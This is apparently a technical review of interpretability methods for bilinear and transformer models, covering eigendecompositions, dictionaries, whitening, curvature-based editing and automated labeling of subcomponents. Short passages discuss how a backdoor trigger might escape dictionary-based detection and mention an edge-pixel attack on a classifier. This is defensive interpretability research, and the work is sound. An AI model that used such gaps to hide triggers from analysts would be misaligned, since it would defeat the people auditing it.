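Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) write in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* that they could not simply reuse the one-layer approach on a three-layer SVHN classifier. They instead decomposed all of its layers jointly, still from the weights alone, and could discard about 70 percent of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear, which let them trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognizable digits. This may not hold for deeper networks. Their ongoing work includes adding the dataset to the decomposition to capture the statistics of the inputs.

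## Where do the output directions come from in deeper bilinear models?

An eigendecomposition explains how a bilinear layer produces its output along one direction, but someone has to choose that direction. Any direction gives an exact decomposition, so the algebra doesn't determine which ones are worth explaining. In a one-layer digit classifier, the obvious choices are the rows of the last matrix, the unembedding.

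A language model's unembedding has one row per token in its vocabulary. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues used these rows to study when a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, predicts the word "swim". The row for "swim" gave eigenvectors that responded to grammatical patterns common to all verbs, so they subtracted from it the average of the rows for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". They could compute the resulting direction without any text, though choosing the verbs took some knowledge of English.

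Researchers can also use the vocabulary to label the layer's inputs. Pearce and colleagues looked for pairs of earlier tokens that make the model predict a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for pairs in which a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", was followed by a comma or a colon. They read this from the weights without running the model on a story.

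A layer in the middle of a deep transformer has no labelled outputs. Its input is the sum of earlier layers' outputs, and it adds its own output to that sum for later layers to use. An analyst could still use a row of the unembedding as an output direction, because the unembedding acts on the same running sum, but this would miss every effect that passes through a later layer. Working backwards from the last layer, as in the two-layer digit classifier, would include those effects, but Pearce and colleagues doubt that this would be useful for realistic models with attention, because the number of eigenvectors grows so quickly.

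### Directions from a dictionary

In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues therefore took the directions from sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder feature has an encoder direction u, and the feature's strength is the dot product of u with the layer's output. With u as the output direction, this strength is xᵀQx, which the weights determine for every input x. The autoencoders then kept the 30 strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features in the autoencoder.

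Pearce and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the features depend on an input dataset. The dataset determines which directions they can ask about, but it doesn't restrict what the weights reveal about a direction once they have it. Suppose, in an invented layer, the output along u is

2(a·x)² + 3(t·x)²

where a and t are perpendicular unit vectors. Ordinary text often points along a and never along t. A dictionary trained on that text could contain u, because a activates it. The eigendecomposition of u would then return t with an eigenvalue of 3, although t never occurred in the text.

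Suppose the layer responds to t by writing to a direction it uses for nothing else. There is no reason for the dictionary to include that direction, so nobody computes its interaction matrix. A backdoor trigger might therefore be easier to find if it activates a behavior the dictionary already represents than if it produces a new one.

### A circuit that negates sentiment

The most detailed language example comes from a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,048 features on the inputs and outputs of its bilinear layers, using about 150 million tokens. They then looked for small circuits within single layers.

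Two output features in layer 4 are active on negations such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad" and "sad". Pearce and colleagues call them the not-good and not-bad features. Their output directions have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are nearly opposite.

Pearce and colleagues explained the not-good feature by calculating how strongly each pair of input features contributes to it. Features that favor negative words interact strongly with negation features, but neither kind interacts much with itself, which resembles a logical AND. When the story so far makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good". The one positive-sentiment feature among the strongest interactions has the opposite sign.

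The eigenvalues fit this account. Two stand out, at 0.62 and −0.66. They have opposite signs and nearly equal size, like the eigenvalues ½ and −½ of the product x₁x₂. Suppose the other eigenvalues were zero and the output were 2c(s·x)(n·x), where s and n are unit vectors for sentiment and negation. The two eigenvalues would then be c(s·n + 1) and c(s·n − 1). Setting these to 0.62 and −0.66 gives c = 0.64 and s·n ≈ −0.03, so the layer would be multiplying two almost perpendicular directions.

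The eigenvectors in this simplified case point along s + n and s − n. Sentiment alone activates both equally, and their contributions nearly cancel. Adding negation strengthens the positive contribution and weakens the negative one.

Pearce and colleagues then ran the model on text and compared the not-good feature's activation with the value computed from the two eigenvectors. The correlation was 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

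| Fact about the circuit | What supplied it |
|---|---|
| The two output directions | A dictionary trained on the layer's outputs |
| Their near opposition, −0.975 | A calculation on that dictionary's own weights |
| The names "not-good" and "not-bad" | Texts on which the features are most active, and the words they favor |
| The input features | A dictionary trained on the layer's inputs |
| The AND-like interactions | The model's weights, once both dictionaries are fixed |
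| The eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66 | The model's weights, once the output direction is fixed |
| The correlations 0.66 and 0.76 | Runs on text |

The weights show how the layer combines its inputs, which an ordinary dictionary does not. But Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so we can't tell from it how often their method produces one this clear.

### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

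In a broader test, Pearce and colleagues approximated many dictionary features using only the top eigenvectors. The features came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each of three language models. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, were trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text.

Approximations using one eigenvector had an average correlation of around 0.65 with a feature's true activation. When they used two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. Squaring 0.75 gives about 0.56, so at that correlation a rescaled approximation accounts for a little over half of the variation in the feature's strength. That is a lot for two directions out of several hundred, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

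These correlations include only inputs on which the feature is active, because Pearce and colleagues consider low values mostly noise and care more about large activations. An approximation could therefore give large values on many inputs where the feature is off and still score well. In the negation circuit, the correlation was lower when all inputs were included.

A low rank doesn't by itself make an output direction meaningful. Each of the layer's internal products (w·x)(v·x) has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever w and v are, so a direction that depends mostly on one product will look low-rank even if that product has no clear interpretation.

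### The same weights with different dictionaries

Pearce and colleagues also found that the fit depends on how long the autoencoder trains. They trained five dictionaries on one layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and again approximated the features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
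| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The language model's weights were the same in all five cases. But an analyst using the first dictionary would conclude that two eigenvectors explain very little about this layer, while one using the last dictionary would conclude that they explain a fair amount. The reconstruction error barely changed, so either analyst would be unlikely to notice the discrepancy from it.

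In the less trained dictionaries, features fell into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low. Longer training moved features into the high-correlation group. One plausible explanation is that the encoder directions were approaching ones that the layer computes in a simple way. If so, an analyst could use the layer's weights to detect poor dictionary features that reconstruction error misses.

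But the result also means that low rank depends on both the layer and the dictionary. The average was still rising at the last doubling, so it's unclear where it would level off. The experiment varied training time but not the kind of text, so it doesn't show how much the choice of corpus matters.

### Higher-order singular value decomposition

Pearce and colleagues found output directions without class labels by taking a singular value decomposition of the whole tensor, a method that also needs no dictionary. They flattened each output's interaction matrix into a row and stacked the rows into one matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which one can split into eigenvectors. This is a simple form of higher-order singular value decomposition.

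For example, suppose a layer's two outputs are 3x₁x₂ and 4x₁x₂. The rows of the stacked matrix are (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0). They are multiples of each other, so the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, which shows that both outputs share one computation. The corresponding output direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the output along it is 5x₁x₂.

A singular value decomposition doesn't always determine the output directions uniquely. If the outputs are x₁² and x₂², the two singular values are equal, so any perpendicular pair of output directions works equally well.

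Pearce and colleagues demonstrated the method on an MNIST model. One direction separated vertical digits from horizontal ones, and the next most important separated digits by the orientation of the top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe. They concluded that the results were not much more interpretable than those from decomposing by digit, but expected the method to be more useful for models with more output classes.

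Superposition would be a problem in a language model, because a layer with 512 outputs has at most 512 of these directions, which must be perpendicular, while the dictionary for the TinyStories model had 2,048 features. Some pairs of features, such as the opposed not-good and not-bad features, can share a direction, but that is unlikely to make up the difference. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor, which would remove the requirement that directions be perpendicular.

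### Taking directions from the later layers

In a deep network, the later layers' weights contain information about which of a middle layer's outputs matter. Dooms and colleagues used this information in 2025 to decompose their three-layer house-number classifier without a dictionary. Their algorithm first works from input to output. It rewrites each layer so that its directions are perpendicular and equally scaled, and moves any leftover scaling into the next layer. It then works back from the output and calculates how strongly the rest of the network depends on each direction passing between two layers.

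The first pass removes the single-layer method's dependence on how the network scales its intermediate values, and the second reveals structure that can't be seen by looking at any one layer. When Dooms and colleagues decomposed the layers separately, the effective number of dimensions at each stage was between 83 and 229, compared with between 2 and 13 using the joint method.

They used test images to check how many dimensions they could discard, and the digit labels gave the final outputs their meaning. The network also contained average activation sizes from training, which they later folded into the weights. The decomposition itself needed no images, but it returns perpendicular directions, so it has the same difficulty with superposition. Its memory use also grows with the cube of the layer width. It requires about 17 million numbers per layer at a width of 256 and would require about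 69 billion at 4,096.

Such methods can now be tried on larger models. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with 500 million parameters, replacing both the usual layers and attention with bilinear versions. These models needed about 4 percent more batches of data to reach the same loss, although Riggs, allowing for caveats, estimates a range from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better.

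Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare whole models, so they don't have to choose output directions. They applied their similarity score to 101 saved versions of a two-layer, attention-only language model trained on the Pile. The score revealed distinct phases of training, while existing measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. Computing the score requires no text, but it shows when the model's function changed without identifying the features involved. To relate the phases to language, they tracked how the model's predictions compared with statistics of short token sequences, which requires text.

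Ordinary transformers are different. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, *TensorLens* represents an entire transformer as one four-dimensional array, but the array depends on the input, so an analyst has to compute a new one for each text.

### Labeled examples instead of a dictionary

A direction can also come from data without a dictionary. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The agent's network used bilinear versions of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

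A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, supplied the output direction for the bilinear layer before it. The probe learned to detect whether the cheese was at one particular position from 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 mazes without cheese. Its weights were then split into directions, and the most important one served as the layer's output direction. The top eigenvectors for that direction together acted as a cheese detector. Finding the direction therefore required labeled mazes, while the analysis of how the layer writes to it was based on the weights.

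Using a probe replaces a large unlabeled dataset with a small labeled one, but the analyst has to choose the concept beforehand. Even an accurate probe may lead the analyst to the wrong layer. Probes placed after whole blocks of the network detected the cheese with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 99 percent or higher, while probes on the bilinear layers' own outputs scored between 0 and 69 percent. Each block also passes its input along unchanged, so much of what a probe detects after a block may have bypassed the bilinear layer inside it.

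The maze-solving agent's possible moves provide output directions, as the digits do in a classifier. Keeping one eigenvector for each move in the final bilinear layer was enough to solve nearly all the mazes. In the middle of the network, each channel had only two nonzero eigenvalues, as any single product of two linear functions must. Oozeer and colleagues concluded that the individual channels were not an informative choice of directions there, and they report "significant challenges" in interpreting the network's units without data.

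### Making the dictionary bilinear

Bilinear autoencoders put the bilinear structure in the dictionary, so they also work on ordinary language models. Each feature has an interaction matrix, and its value is a quadratic function of the activation, whereas a feature of a standard autoencoder measures how far the activation points along one direction. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) presents these features as ones that can be analyzed without inputs, because an eigendecomposition of this matrix shows which activations each feature responds to.

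However, the matrix belongs to the autoencoder, which has to be trained on activations. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on activations from Qwen 3.5, an existing language model. Analyzing one of these features shows what the autoencoder has learned about those activations, but not how Qwen's weights produce them. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* leaves tracing features across layers to future work.

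In the experiments, the apparent rank also depended strongly on the form of the dictionary. When the autoencoder had to build each feature from a few shared directions, five dimensions captured most features well. Without this constraint, most features used nearly all the available dimensions.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. Individual features agreed by 15 to 50 percent, but the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90 percent when the sparsity settings were similar. The autoencoders' feature dictionaries contained much the same information but divided it differently. An analyst explaining a bilinear layer still has to pick one output direction at a time, so analysts using two equally good dictionaries could get exact explanations of different parts of the same layer's output.

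## Does a large eigenvalue show that a direction matters in use?

For a chosen output direction, the eigendecomposition gives a list of input directions, and analysts usually look at the ones with the largest eigenvalues. But an eigenvector e with eigenvalue λ contributes λ(e·x)² to the output, so its contribution also depends on how far the input x extends along e.

Take an invented layer whose interaction matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), written diag(4, 1) for short. Its output is 4x₁² + x₂². Suppose both numbers average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The average contributions are

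4 × 0.1² = 0.04 and 1 × 1² = 1

The direction with the smaller eigenvalue supplies 96 percent of the average output, so eigenvalues can mislead in the same way as singular values.

The average can also be misleading. Suppose x₁ is 10 or −10, equally often, on one input in 10,000, and zero on all other inputs. Its standard deviation is still 0.1 and its average contribution 0.04, but it contributes 400 on those rare inputs.

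### The ranking needs a measure of length

Eigenvalues are often said not to depend on coordinates. That is true of a matrix that turns each vector into another vector in the same space. An interaction matrix is used differently, to turn each vector into a number. If x = Ax′ for some invertible matrix A, then

xᵀQx = x′ᵀ(AᵀQA)x′

so the same function has the matrix AᵀQA in the new coordinates. With A = diag(0.1, 1), which measures each number in standard deviations, diag(4, 1) becomes diag(0.04, 1) and the ranking reverses. With A = diag(0.5, 1) it becomes the identity matrix, and there is no top eigenvector at all.

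Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem, says what survives every such change: the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues, and therefore the rank. These can be informative. Two positive eigenvalues and no others mean that this layer's output is never negative, whatever the input. But they don't determine which squares make up the output. For example,

4x₁² + x₂² = ⅕(4x₁ + x₂)² + ⅘(x₁ − x₂)²

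This is also an eigendecomposition, in the coordinates 4x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Any input direction that gives a nonzero output is the top eigenvector under some measure of length.

The law guarantees only that the exact rank stays the same when the coordinates change. When researchers call a trained layer "low-rank", they usually mean that most of its eigenvalues are small, and the relative sizes of eigenvalues can change with the coordinates. The matrix diag(1, 0.01) appears to have one important direction, but it becomes the identity if we measure the second coordinate in units ten times as large.

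Networks have this freedom in their hidden layers, as in the rescaled version of x₁x₂ discussed earlier. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* gives another example, from the last step of a language model. Transforming the context vectors by any invertible matrix and the token vectors by a matching one leaves every predicted probability the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied such transformations to the representations of an image classifier. Stronger transformations distorted cosine similarities more and changed which images were nearest neighbors, although the network still computed the same function.

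"Top eigenvector" therefore has a meaning only after someone chooses a measure of length. Pearce and colleagues choose the ordinary length of a vector in the network's own coordinates. The joint decomposition by Dooms and colleagues does not depend on how hidden layers are scaled, so the only remaining choice is how to scale the input.

### When ordinary length is a reasonable choice

Many language models normalize a layer's input, for instance by dividing it by its root mean square, so that every input vector has the same length. This removes much of the freedom to change coordinates. Stretching one axis before the normalization would change what the network computes, but rotating all the axes together would not, because rotations are orthogonal transformations. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) notes that, for learned embeddings, orthogonal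 transformations preserve inner products and singular values, while other invertible transformations need not.

However, normalization usually comes with learned gains, which then multiply each coordinate. With gains of 0.5 and 2, the matrix diag(4, 1) acts on the normalized vector as diag(1, 4), so ignoring the gains reverses the ranking. An analyst can correct for this without data by multiplying the gains into the layer's weights before computing eigenvalues.

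Uneven use is harder to deal with, because normalization fixes a vector's total length but not how that length is divided among directions. The vectors (1, 1) and (0.1, 1.41) are about equally long, but on the second, the invented layer's contributions are 0.04 and 1.99. Real representations can be very uneven. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured the effective rank of two image encoders, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. It was 95 out of 768 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 205 for DINOv2, and these leading directions carried 66 to 69 percent of the vectors' norm.

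Ordinary length is easier to justify for pixels, because they all run from black to white on the same scale. But Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for their digit classifiers in a 512-dimensional embedding and then converted them to pixels. Ranking directions by eigenvalue can give a different order in the embedding than in pixel space. For example, if an embedding triples the second of two pixels and leaves the first unchanged, the layer diag(4, 1) computes 4p₁² + 9p₂², so the first pixel has the larger eigenvalue in the embedding but the smaller one in pixel space. One could instead decompose the pixel version, EᵀQE, which also requires no images.

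Their training also helped make ordinary pixel length an appropriate measure. The standard setup added random noise with a norm of 0.5 to the images, while an average digit has a norm of about 0.3. The noise was equally strong in every pixel, so the training inputs varied in all directions. This may help explain why the few directions with the largest eigenvalues were enough for accurate classification.

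Ignoring how often inputs use a direction can also help someone looking for a backdoor, because a data-weighted ranking would put unused directions last. If x₁ had a standard deviation of 0.001, its average contribution would be only 0.000004, but its eigenvalue would still be 4. The edge pixels that Pearce and colleagues exploited in an attack are a real example.

This argument supports ignoring frequency, but it doesn't establish how to measure the length of a change. Eigenvalues rank directions by the effect of an equally long change in each, and bounds derived from them use the same measure of length. An attacker who edits an image controls pixels, not hidden activations, and equally long changes in a hidden layer may require very different changes to the image. In a language model, the attacker chooses tokens, and changes to tokens have no obvious length.

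An analyst with some data can compute both the eigenvalue and the average contribution. In the invented layer, these are 4 and 0.04, which shows that the layer is sensitive to the direction but that inputs in the data have only a small component along it.

### Taking the measure from activations

The most direct way to take a measure from data is to use the activation covariance Σ, the matrix of variances and covariances of the layer's inputs. Whitening rescales the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction, and the interaction matrix becomes

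Σ^½ Q Σ^½

If the inputs average zero, the eigenvalues of this matrix add up to the layer's average output. In the example they are 0.04 and 1. They also no longer depend on the network's coordinates, because stretching an axis changes Q and Σ in opposite ways. But they depend on the dataset, and swapping the two standard deviations would change them to 4 and 0.01.

The correction can be large. In an experiment on digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* found activation variances from about 0.015 to 36.6 along the principal directions. If those activations were inputs to a bilinear layer, an eigenvalue along the lowest-variance direction would have to be about 2,400 times as large as one along the highest-variance direction for the variation along each to add the same amount to the average output.

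Whitening has a drawback when analysts also use it to compare activations, because distances between whitened vectors mostly reflect the directions that the encoder uses least. After whitening, CLIP's 95 leading directions account for only 95/768, or 12 percent, of the average squared length.

In their 2026 report on parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues used data weighting to check whether different attention heads read the same information. For a head whose combined value and output weights are W, the matrix WᵀW describes what the head reads and how strongly. They compared two heads by computing the cosine similarity between these matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. They warn that the result may mislead because the network "does not use every subspace equally". For the weighted version, they scaled each head's weights along each principal direction of the activations by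 how much the activations vary in that direction.

Suppose two heads have the reading matrices diag(4, 1) and diag(4, 0). Their unweighted similarity is 0.97. If the data have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 along the two directions, weighting by the data changes the matrices to diag(0.04, 1) and diag(0.04, 0), and the similarity falls to 0.04. It falls because both heads read the first direction, where the data vary little, but only one reads the second, where the data vary more.

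The weighted version can also focus on one behavior by including only the text on which a particular subcomponent is important, but the result then applies only to that text. The calculation subtracts the average activation, so it gives no weight to anything that both heads read identically on every input. Activations can also vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on later layers.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to account for those later layers. Their method whitens each layer's activations and drops directions with almost no variance. Working back from the output, it calculates how strongly the next layer's features respond to small changes in each direction, across the whole dataset. It then aligns the axes with the directions that produce the strongest responses and scales each axis according to the strength of its response.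 A direction ranks highly only if the activations vary along it and it affects the next layer.

This helped in small networks. Across five transformers trained on modular addition, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions under principal component analysis but only 3 under the new method. In an image classifier, the method found a single direction for telling animals from vehicles, which principal component analysis had spread over several. On GPT-2 small, the top four directions mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and the others were no easier to interpret than principal components. The researchers concluded that the method could not be applied to large language models in its current form. Like singular value decomposition, the method also can't separate features in superposition.

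### Taking the measure from the loss

One can also rank pieces of a weight matrix by how much the model's loss depends on them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights change in a given direction. Their approximation needs two statistics, which they collected from about 20 million tokens:

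A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. Each pair of eigenvectors, v of A and u of G, gives a rank-one piece uvᵀ, and the product of their eigenvalues determines its place in the list. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, the size of the weights along that piece does not affect the order.

They tested both rankings by removing low-ranked pieces to suppress memorized training data. The language models were versions of OLMo-2. Ten percent of the vision model's training images had random labels.

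| Test | Before editing | Edited by singular value | Edited by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B language model, memorized training text recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 7B language model, memorized quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| 1B language model, memorized quotations recited exactly | 98.5% | 39.6% | 27.7% |
| Vision model, accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

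Curvature worked better on the vision model and on the smaller language model's quotations, but on the larger language model the two were about equal. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest singular directions may line up with the directions along which its inputs vary most, though they did not test this directly. If training tends to produce such alignment, large singular values, and perhaps large eigenvalues, will often indicate directions that matter in use. This is the best empirical argument for ranking by weights alone, but someone still has to check whether the alignment holds in a particular network. The edits also depended on data, because the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

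Ranking by average curvature also puts specialized directions near the bottom, even if they matter a great deal on a few kinds of input. After the edit removed the low-ranked directions, the 7B model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 66 to 74 percent on mathematics and 74 to 86 percent on recalling facts without a source text. On one word problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common kinds of facts barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent.

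Curvature also depends on the convention about length, because it measures the effect of a weight change of fixed length. Rescaling matching rows of W and V in a bilinear layer can leave the layer's function unchanged while changing the curvature along both rows.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, kept the gradients of individual inputs separate instead of averaging them. For each input, they drew a second at random and calculated how the weights would have to change to move the first input's output towards or away from the second's. They then looked for a set of directions in parameter space that would let them reconstruct each gradient from only a few of the directions. On the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, they recovered directions almost exactly parallel to the five features.

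This method can keep a rare direction if it explains the gradients of the few inputs that use it, but those inputs must be in the sample. The result may also depend on what each output is compared with. Chrisman and colleagues compared outputs with a random one, but they also considered a uniform output and the average output, and all three seemed reasonable in early trials that were not rigorous. Their reconstruction error uses ordinary length in parameter space, so this method also depends on both a choice of data and a convention about scale.

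## How do the components get a meaning?

After finding and ranking components, an analyst still has to work out what each one does. A subcomponent is a pair of vectors, and a reader can't tell from several hundred numbers whether it relates to verbs or brackets. In the digit classifiers, the vectors were pictures that people could recognize, but in language models, researchers mostly infer a component's meaning from the text on which the model uses it.

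### Two definitions of "active"

Bushnaq and colleagues measure in two ways how active a subcomponent uvᵀ is on a token. One is causal importance, the predicted value from 0 to 1. The other is the subcomponent's activation:

activation = ‖u‖ (v·x)

Here x is the vector entering the weight matrix and ‖u‖ is the length of u. This number is high whenever the subcomponent responds strongly to the input, even if a later layer suppresses the effect.

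The two measures can lead to different names for the same subcomponent. Subcomponent 308 of the second layer's query matrix has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", so by that measure it detects linking verbs. But it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem", and not after "he" or "they". A query changes the output only if an earlier token supplies a matching key. Of the two keys that best match this query, one responds to "it" and the other to "there", "here" and "it". By causal importance, the subcomponent helps to detect phrases like "there is" and "it seems". The detection is imprecise, because a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

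### Automated labels

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on its training distribution to name subcomponents in bulk. For each subcomponent, they collected up to 30 random examples in which its causal importance was above 0.1, with 20 tokens of context on either side. They also recorded which tokens tended to occur at those positions and which tokens the model predicted there. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro this evidence, the subcomponent's layer, and how often it was active, and Gemini returned a label of about eight words.

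Only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents have labels, because rarer ones don't provide enough examples to label them reliably. A mechanism that is rarely active on the training text therefore has no label.

Many of the subcomponents have narrow roles. In the second layer's value matrix, one responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words that indicate when something happens, such as "December" and "2002". Other subcomponents have less informative labels. One is labeled as active on most tokens, and another as having no clear pattern.

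The researchers also found labels that were incomplete or wrong:

- Two query subcomponents are mostly active just after the first token of a passage, which their labels missed. The labeling prompt shows the surrounding words but doesn't number their positions, which may be why.
- A subcomponent in the third layer matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, but its label doesn't mention this.
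- A subcomponent whose label ties it to mathematical notation is sometimes slightly active outside it.
- One label mentions names, citations and formatting. When the researchers read the examples themselves, the subcomponent seemed to be predicting something between an opening delimiter and a closing one, but they couldn't tell which delimiters.

These cases came up during a detailed study of a few behaviors, so they don't show how common such errors are among the 10,000 labels.

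A small sample can also miss a second role. Suppose a subcomponent has one role in 99 percent of its uses and another in the remaining 1 percent. The chance that 30 random examples include no case of the second role is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. If the second role occurs only on text unlike the Pile, more examples from the Pile won't reveal it.

### Intruder detection

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to test how coherent the examples are. A language-model judge tries to pick the odd text out, and guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The more the active examples have in common, the easier the task should be.

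Scores were much better when the researchers counted a subcomponent as active only if its causal importance was at least 0.1. With that cutoff, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to reconstruct each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. The researchers justify the cutoff by its small effect on performance. The model's loss on held-out text is 2.94 when it runs with only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero, and 2.95 when the threshold is 0.1.

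The judge doesn't see the labels, so a high score means the examples resemble one another, not that the label describes them correctly. The result may not hold for larger models, since components from the same method scored at chance on the Gemma-2-2b matrix mentioned earlier.

### When a component is active and what it does

Examples show when the model uses a component, but not always what the component contributes. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced part of this prediction to a path from the embedding of "princess" to an attention subcomponent in the last layer. When they ablated that subcomponent, the top prediction changed to "his".

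The matching path for "prince" is less specific. Its subcomponents are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, so a label based on examples might not mention gender. But when the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents they had found sufficient for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. An analyst could hardly have guessed this from the examples, and the test required running the model on a chosen sentence.

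### Two measures of interaction in attention

A component's function may be easier to read from the weights in attention. In each attention head, the current token produces a query and each earlier token produces a key. The head compares the query with each key to get a score, and a higher score means more attention to that earlier token. The query and key matrices each split into subcomponents, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one from each matrix.

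Let x be the vector for the current token and y the vector for a token τ positions earlier. For a query subcomponent u_q v_qᵀ and a key subcomponent u_k v_kᵀ, Bushnaq and colleagues define

data-dependent strength = (v_q·x) (v_k·y) (u_qᵀ R_τ u_k)

where u_q and u_k are restricted to the head in question. R_τ is the rotation that the model's position encoding applies for a distance of τ tokens. Adding up all the pairs gives the head's score, apart from what the remainders contribute. An analyst can therefore subtract one pair and see how the attention changes.

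The second measure leaves out the particular tokens:

static strength = s_q s_k ‖v_q‖ ‖v_k‖ (u_qᵀ R_τ u_k)

The static strength uses the lengths of v_q and v_k in place of the two dot products. Apart from the signs s_q and s_k, it is the contribution the pair would make if both inputs had length one and pointed exactly along v_q and v_k. Real inputs may never do so, so a pair with a high static strength may contribute little in practice. To compare heads, the researchers also subtract each head's average and divide by its standard deviation.

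Each of s_q and s_k is the sign (1 or −1) of its subcomponent's average activation over the tokens on which that subcomponent is causally important. The researchers write that they "cheat slightly" here, because this average comes from data.

### Why the weights leave the sign open

They need the sign because

uvᵀ = (−u)(−v)ᵀ

Reversing both vectors gives exactly the same matrix, so the weights don't determine whether v·x is positive or negative in use.

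In an invented example, a pair has v_q and v_k of length one and u_qᵀ R_τ u_k = 2. On actual text, v_q·x = −3 and v_k·y = 4, so the pair contributes −3 × 4 × 2 = −24, which reduces attention. Reversing both vectors of the query subcomponent changes v_q·x to 3 and u_qᵀ R_τ u_k to −2, but the contribution is still −24. The static strength is also the same in both descriptions, −2, if it includes the signs s_q and s_k. Without them, it would be 2 in the first description and −2 in the second.

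Without data, an analyst can see how a pair's strength changes with distance, but not whether the pair attracts or repels attention. The second layer has 15 living query subcomponents and 48 living key subcomponents, so 63 signs determine the direction of all 720 pairs. That is little information compared with the roughly 13 billion tokens used for the decomposition, so "slightly" seems fair.

But a single sign is misleading if the model uses a subcomponent in both directions, as it seems to do with some. Suppose v_q·x is 3 on 60 percent of the tokens that matter and −3 on the other 40 percent. The average is 0.6, so s_q is 1, but the static strength has the wrong sign for 40 percent of the uses. To address this, the labeling prompt for the language model includes a note that the overall sign is arbitrary, but that a difference in sign between two groups of examples may indicate two roles.

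The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer don't have this problem. An eigenvector's contribution, λ(e·x)², stays the same if we replace e with −e, because the layer multiplies e·x by itself, whereas attention multiplies dot products from two different tokens. The weights determine the sign of λ, which shows whether the contribution raises or lowers the output.

An eigenvector responds equally to x and −x, so an analyst has to find out which of the two occurs in practice before naming the direction.

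### The previous-token behavior

Many language models have an attention head that attends mostly to the token before the current one. Bushnaq and colleagues found one in the second layer of their model by averaging attention over text and over sequences of random tokens. It places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in that layer also attend to it, but less strongly.

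To find the cause, the researchers looked at the largest and most frequently active subcomponents of the query and key matrices. Query subcomponent 316, which is causally important on 96.7 percent of tokens, and key subcomponent 329, which is causally important on 99.8 percent, each came first by both criteria. The researchers say this agreement may be a coincidence, but ranking the subcomponents by size alone would have led to the same pair.

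In several heads, the pair's static strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which suggests that the two subcomponents produce the previous-token behavior across heads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this observational evidence. The static strength doesn't show how far real inputs point along v_q and v_k, or whether other pairs outweigh this one.

They therefore ablated the layer's query subcomponents on a set of prompts. Ablating subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any of the others had no distinguishable effect.

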